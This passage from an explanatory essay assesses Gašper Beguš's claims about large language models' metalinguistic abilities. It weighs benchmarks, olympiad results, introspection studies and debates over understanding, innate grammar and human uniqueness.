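The trees are also hard to compare. Beguš's models wrote theirs as code, while o3-mini-high was asked to draw them by Murphy and colleagues, who admit that its mistakes might come from the drawing and not from its analysis. The model may instead have added the extra "met" to repair the sentence, since "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met met John" is grammatical. It should still have said that a verb was missing, and Murphy and colleagues report that the tree did not fit the model's own interpretation.

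In their reply to Beguš, they argue that metalinguistic understanding requires a model of the world separate from language. This premise comes from their theory, and none of the 26 prompts tests it. Results from one model also cannot show that more computing power would not help, since that would require comparing models.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on what models represent internally, also gives a more favorable picture. It concludes that language models have "remarkable syntactic capabilities". Models that do well on some syntactic phenomena tend to do well on others, which suggests a general ability. Models are weaker where syntax interacts with meaning, as it does in several of Murphy's prompts, including the comparisons and the salmon sentence.

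### Tests on many languages

Most of the items in both studies were in English. In *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from published grammars of 18 languages, most of them spoken in Africa and the Pacific. Each of the 19,612 examples is a sentence with a missing word, and the model chooses among four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The researchers first added a gloss, which labels the meaning and grammatical function of each part of the sentence, then the relevant passage from the grammar, and finally an English translation.

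| Information given | DeepSeek-R1 32B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| Gloss added | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| Grammar passage added | 65.5% | 57.3% |
| Translation added | 81.2% | 73.9% |

Both models date from 2025, and Yang and colleagues could not afford to test the largest models of the time. The improvement from the grammar passage shows that the models could apply a written rule to an unfamiliar language. The top scores overstate this ability, however, because the translation often reveals what the missing word means. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, the translation alone helped more than the gloss and the grammar passage together (68.5% against 59.5%). Meaning was not always enough to choose the right form. In Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, the answer to one item was *zane=me*, "with this", but DeepSeek-R1 chose *zane*, "this".

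Yang and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking models to reason step by step. This complicates Beguš's suggestion that o1 succeeded because of its chain of thought, though choosing a word takes fewer steps than drawing a syntactic tree.

In October 2025, Taguchi and Sproat reported a test of whether models can follow the grammar of an invented language, using 45 English sentences and nine invented grammars. The models had to rearrange each sentence and add grammatical labels, one feature at a time. The error score combines mistakes in word order and in labels, and zero is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 14.7 after seeing a summary of the grammar and four worked examples. Without them, it scored 54.2. With the examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.2 and GPT-5 scored 34.8.

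The models did worse on unusual grammars. Their error score averaged about 28 for a grammar inspired by Welsh and 85 for one that combined several rare features. Taguchi and Sproat point out that a model that understands what an object is should find it no harder to move the object to an unusual position than to a common one. They suspect that the models were trained on few descriptions of languages with the rarer orders. But even in the hardest language, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close on "The children played in the park". It put the words in the right order and marked "park" as a location, but left the English "in" beside it. Each result comes from a single run, and no linguist took the test for comparison.

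In February 2026, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues reported much worse results in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*. They turned each of the 192 features in a database of 2,660 languages into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a language has one word for both "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o, a 2024 model without a chain of thought, averaged 36.7%. Random guessing would give 23.4%, and always choosing the most common answer to each question would give 53.9%.

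This is mostly a test of memory, because the model received no data from the language and had to answer without explaining. GPT-4o scored 27.8% on Imonda, but a linguist who had never read about the language could not answer the questions either. Its score of 69.8% on English is more informative, because a model that knows English well could work out many of the answers from its own examples.

### Linguistics olympiad problems

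Linguistics olympiads, contests for secondary school students, offer a better test of analysis. Contestants receive a small set of words or sentences from an unfamiliar language, work out its rules and use them to translate new examples. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, caution that such problems barely resemble fieldwork, where the data are incomplete and may not point to one solution. But models still have to discover the rules themselves, as in Beguš's phonology task.

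*The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bean and colleagues in which the best model scored only 38.7% on the harder problems from British contests. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, got everything right on the first-stage translation puzzles about word structure but scored 2% and 0% on the second-stage ones. Each figure is an average of only two puzzles.

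The strongest evidence so far comes from the International Linguistics Olympiad of July 2026. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five problems of the individual contest, which no model could have seen. Members of the official jury graded the answers, including the explanations, without knowing which model had written them.

| System | Jury's score | Equivalent result |
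|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | Gold medal (70.0 or more) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | Silver medal (58.4 or more) |
| Best answers of four mid-size open models | 20.3 | No award |
| Top entry limited to one modest graphics chip | 5.9 | Bottom 5% of contestants |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have placed fourth in a year with 255 contestants. Beguš's study had no such comparison with humans, though the contestants were gifted students, not professional linguists. Memorization probably explains little of the result. When Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and the background information, Claude's score on an automatic measure fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the margin of error.

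The jurors found weaknesses in the models' explanations. Students tended to build one compact account of a language, while the models often reasoned from one question to the next. In the problem on Yélî Dnye, another language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini repeatedly derived the names of objects from doubled color words. When a later question was directly about how the color words were formed, it switched to the correct analysis, in which some color words come from doubling. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation of each question, which probably made such contradictions more likely. This instruction does not explain why every model missed the Komnzo verb marker *-a-*, which some students found.

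## What Beguš concludes about understanding, innate grammar and human uniqueness

In public, Beguš draws wider conclusions from his experiments than he does in his paper. He told Pohl, for the University of California's announcement, that the most advanced models "can reflect on how language is organized". In October 2025 he told Quanta Magazine that the results show a steady "chipping away" at properties of language that people had thought were exclusively human. The political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed him at length on the podcast The Good Fight, in the episode *Gašper Beguš on Why Language Doesn’t Make Humans Special*, released on January 24, 2026. Later that month Beguš gave a talk at OpenAI, which the company published as *Event Replay* (2026).

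None of these statements is an outright claim that models understand language. In Pohl's account, Beguš said the findings advance the debate over whether AI "understands" language or merely mimics it, but he did not take a side. In the podcast, Mounk said that chatbots' answers indicate "some kind of understanding", and Beguš replied by describing what the models can do. He said they have "metalinguistic awareness" and learn concepts about the world in ways similar to ours. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, states more directly that LLMs "appear to possess some understanding of language".

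### The stochastic parrot

Mounk asked Beguš about the charge that LLMs are "stochastic parrots". The term comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had made the underlying argument in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation because its training data contains only the forms.

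Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who asks how to fight it off with sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

Beguš told Mounk that the models' performance is too impressive to "reduce everything they do to a very simple operation". He also said that humans are stochastic parrots "in a sense", a view he called somewhat controversial.

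The first answer misses part of Bender and Koller's argument. They could accept that a model's operations are very complex, because their point is about what is missing from its training data. To answer them, Beguš would need evidence that the models grasp meaning, and most of his tests provide little. The invented words in the phonology task had no meanings, so success on it showed only an ability to handle form.

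The ambiguous sentences are better evidence. For "Eliza wanted her cast out", o1 correctly paraphrased both trees, one as being about a medical cast and the other as being about expelling someone. That takes more than skill with a notation. Bender and Koller could still object that a paraphrase is just more text. But if that objection is sound, no written test could show understanding in a model or a student.

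They also accept that a system might learn meaning if its training data included something besides form, such as a record of what speakers were referring to. This exception matters more now than it did in 2020, because developers train many current LLMs on images as well as text, and on feedback about whether their answers are correct or useful.

Form alone can sometimes reveal more than the octopus story suggests. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found that the model's internal state encoded which player held each square, and when they altered that state, the model predicted moves that fit the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) approaches understanding in the same way, by asking whether models rely on superficial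 statistics or form internal structures comparable to ours. Othello is an easy case, though, because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a text about bears leaves out most of what there is to know about them.

The second answer, that humans are parrots too, conflicts with Beguš's account of how children learn. He told Mounk that a baby sometimes sees an apple while hearing "apple", sometimes sees one without hearing the word, and sometimes hears the word without seeing one, and must work out that the word and the fruit belong together. Bender and Koller say a model trained on text lacks that link between a word and a thing. Humans may learn by imitation and statistics, as Beguš thinks, without being parrots in the sense Bender and her colleagues meant.

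Beguš's view of thought also complicates his case for understanding. In Chomsky's tradition, complex thought depends on language. Beguš leans toward the view that language puts already finished thoughts into words, though he says the question is still open. He cites people with aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) who can still do mathematics. If he is right, fluent language alone is weak evidence of thought, in a machine or anyone else, so his case has to rest on the analyses.

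### Whether a model's analysis describes its own processing

Beguš and his co-authors call their method "behavioral interpretability". They suggest that the trees a model produces when asked to analyze sentences might show whether it has access to the linguistic structure behind its ordinary output. But Futrell and Mahowald think it possible that a model answers questions about grammar with one system and writes with another. If so, a correct tree need not reveal the structures behind the model's own sentences.

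Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested a simpler version of this question on 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, which makes one grammatical and the other not. For each pair they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

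preference for S₁ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the second measure, they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers.

Most models were accurate by both measures, but the measures often disagreed about which sentences were good, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They should if the model has privileged access to its own grammar, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

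They conclude that models' statements about grammar reflect real knowledge, but not the same knowledge that models use to assign probabilities to sentences. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy had already warned against treating these statements and probabilities as interchangeable.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, argues that neither prompting nor probabilities has to be the true measure. He studied sentences whose meaning depends on stress. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, and nothing else to anyone. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak tested 17 models on 282 pairs like this, marking stress with capitals, boldface and similar devices. Every model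 did better than chance when judged by its probabilities. When he asked the models to choose the better sentence, the small ones did poorly, but some of the larger ones did far better than when judged by their probabilities.

He suspected that models seldom write stressed words unprompted and that this distorts the probabilities. So he replaced the capitals with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$". Accuracy fell on both measures, but proportionally more on the probabilities. Pasternak compares the probabilities to producing language and the answers to comprehending it, and he treats production and comprehension as two sides of one competence.

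Neither study asked for syntactic trees or included o1, so they don't show how o1 arrived at its analyses. But their results make it risky to assume that a tree shows how the model processed the sentence. Beguš also told Mounk that a model's chain of thought is sometimes "complete gibberish" even when the final answer is correct. His paper says it "remains to be seen" whether LLMs can analyze their own grammar by drawing on their knowledge of language, as linguists do with their native languages. A correct tree still counts as a correct analysis, since a linguist can also diagram a sentence without knowing how the brain processes it.

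### Whether models make innate grammar unnecessary

Beguš made his strongest theoretical claim to Mounk. He said that because LLMs "are able to do language now", the idea that language needs a "prearranged, innate program" is "gone", and a general-purpose device for finding patterns is enough. He explained the idea historically, saying that linguists of the 1960s modeled language on the computers of their time, which followed preprogrammed if-then rules, whereas neural networks learn tendencies from data.

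His paper is much more cautious. In a footnote, Beguš and colleagues write that they "do not aim to argue for or against specific claims in linguistics". In another, they note that LLMs receive far more examples than a child but lack the information in sound and gesture, and they leave open whether grammars are learnable from statistics alone. The models' skill with syntactic trees could not settle the matter, because Beguš and colleagues prompted them to assume X-bar theory, which comes from Chomsky's tradition, and a model can apply a theory correctly whether or not the theory is true.

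Even in the interview, Beguš said of LLMs, "I don't think they tell us how humans learn language." He thinks they show the limits of what a machine can learn. This weakens the claim that the innate program is gone. LLMs do refute the idea that no learner could master a human language without an inborn grammar. But the argument from scarce data is about children, and LLMs learn from far more data than children get, so their success does not show that a child could learn language without inborn help.

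Piantadosi reaches a similar conclusion to Beguš's and develops it further. He argues that LLMs learned syntax without built-in grammar, and that they represent syntax and meaning together, whereas Chomsky separates them. He attributes their success to probability, which Chomsky had dismissed as irrelevant to grammar. He considers LLMs better theories of language than any produced by generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded.

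Roni Katzir replied in 2023 that LLMs are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. A speaker can recognize that a sentence is unlikely but grammatical, or common but ungrammatical. An LLM assigns a probability to every string of words, and that number doesn't separate how likely a sentence is from whether it is grammatical. Katzir also argued that a theory of human language should explain why unrelated languages share certain restrictions, and that nothing about a general-purpose learner would lead us to expect them.

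Beguš himself gave an example of such a restriction at OpenAI. Some languages form questions by changing word order, but no human language forms negative sentences that way. He said that Chomsky's followers attribute this to an inborn ability, while others think that languages evolved to be efficient and easy to learn. He described the dispute as decades old, which is hard to reconcile with his remark, made the same month, that the innate program is gone.

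Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Katzir tested the argument from scarce data most directly, by examining networks trained on about as much language as a child receives. One test case was a rule about questions that span two joined clauses. English allows "I know which film Ana wrote and Ben directed", where "film" is the missing object of both verbs, but not "I know which film Ana wrote and Ben directed it". The networks did not learn such patterns adequately. One model improved considerably when the researchers added artificial examples to its training data, which suggests that it could learn the pattern but that ordinary language contained too few examples.

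That result favors Chomsky's side, because children do learn these patterns. It also shows why the success of an LLM trained on hundreds of billions of words cannot settle the question. But it doesn't show that what children bring to the task is specific to grammar, and a different kind of network might need fewer examples.

Some generative linguists accept part of the criticism. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024), Cristiano Chesi wrote that Piantadosi's attack was ruthless and that generative linguists deserved it. He conceded that there is evidence against the argument from scarce data and that his field's notion of simplicity needs work. He called for more precise formal theories and a standard set of data to test them on. But he still defended formal grammar, arguing that computational and experimental researchers who ignore it will find it hard to explain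 language because they lack general principles precise enough to test.

### Networks that learn from sound

Beguš told Mounk that researchers should distinguish "an engineering product" from a scientific simulation. In addition to using LLMs, he builds neural networks that learn from recorded speech, as babies do, and not from text. These are generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into sound, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish that sound from real recordings. The generator never receives the recordings and improves only by making sounds that the discriminator is more likely to classify as real.

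In *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020), Beguš used this method on a rule of English pronunciation. English speakers release a puff of air after the p in "pit" but hardly any after the p in "spit", and the same goes for t and k. He trained a network on short clips of both kinds, without labeling the sounds or stating the rule. The network learned to make the puff shorter after an s. But in some of its outputs, the puff after an s was longer than in any such clip it had trained on, so the network was not just replaying its data. Beguš compares these errors to the speech of young children, who sometimes make the same mistake.

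He also found input numbers that controlled whether the output contained an s. He could add the sound or make it fainter by changing them. He takes this as evidence that something like a linguist's symbol can emerge in a network that starts without any.

In later versions, a third network has to recover a hidden code from the generator's sounds, so the sounds must carry information as well as resemble speech. Beguš calls this combination "informative imitation" and proposes it as the basic principle of language. In 2023 he and two colleagues reported that such networks, trained only on single words, began to produce two or three words in a row. At OpenAI he described this as simple syntax.

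The speech networks are a fairer model of a child than an LLM, but they have learned much less. The rule about the puff of air depends only on the neighboring sound, and two words in a row do not by themselves form a phrase. Chomsky's argument concerns rules that depend on phrases inside phrases, such as the rule for forming questions, and the networks have not come close to learning those. Their results support the view that some sound patterns need no inborn rules, which is a narrower claim than the one Beguš made to Mounk.

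### Language as a continuum

If language is informative imitation, other species might have it to some degree. Beguš told Mounk that language is "a continuum" and that humans may just have a more complex form of it than whales do. He points to sperm whales, which learn their calls, have dialects and produce clicks with acoustic patterns that he compares to vowels. He acknowledges that no one has really found recursion in wild animals, though he expects this may change.

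Beguš also uses language models to question human uniqueness. He said at OpenAI that if a machine can learn and analyze language, then you don't have to be human to do so, and other species might have something complex too. He told Quanta Magazine, "It appears that we're less unique than we previously thought we were."

LLMs show that something other than a human can learn a human language. They are much weaker evidence about animals, because LLMs learn language entirely from text that people wrote, so the case for whales has to rest on research about whales. As far as anyone knows, humans are still the only species that developed a language with recursion.

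### Originality

In January 2026, Beguš told Mounk that the models are "very creative" but "not necessarily original", by which he meant proposing something no one has proposed before. His example of originality was the painter Modigliani, who did more than combine existing styles. Quanta Magazine had made a similar point in its own voice three months earlier, writing that no model had yet "come up with anything original" or taught us something new about language.

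Beguš did not think this limit was permanent. He suspected that companies train their models to be too polite for bold science. At OpenAI he said that the next big threshold for him would be an original result that is easy to verify, and that it has been difficult to bet against the models.

Mathematics passed that threshold within six months. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. The conjecture remained open from 1939 until a counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved it in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample was new, but it is less clear that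 it is original in the way Modigliani was, since it settles an old question and does not by itself create a new way of doing mathematics.

Linguistics offers fewer opportunities for this kind of success. Linguists seldom have a proof to check, and they can disagree for decades over two analyses that fit the same sentences. Decipherment might come closest. Beguš said he would count it as a big breakthrough if a model could read Rongorongo, the undeciphered script of Easter Island. Progress on everyday research has also been slow. In April 2026, Schneider and Anastasopoulos wrote that they knew of no substantial progress in making LLMs part of the work of field linguists or typologists, who compare the world's languages.

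Beguš's own research contains two partial examples. He and his colleagues built a system in which several LLMs invent new languages together, including one for an imaginary octopus-like species that communicates through colors and gestures. Inventing these languages does not explain any existing one. The whale "vowels" are closer to a discovery. Beguš trained one of his speech networks to imitate sperm whale clicks, and examining what its internal units had encoded led him to the frequencies within the clicks. Researchers had mostly studied the number and timing of clicks. Beguš compares the network to a metal detector because it showed researchers where to look. They still had to find the patterns, which became clear only after they removed the silences between clicks.
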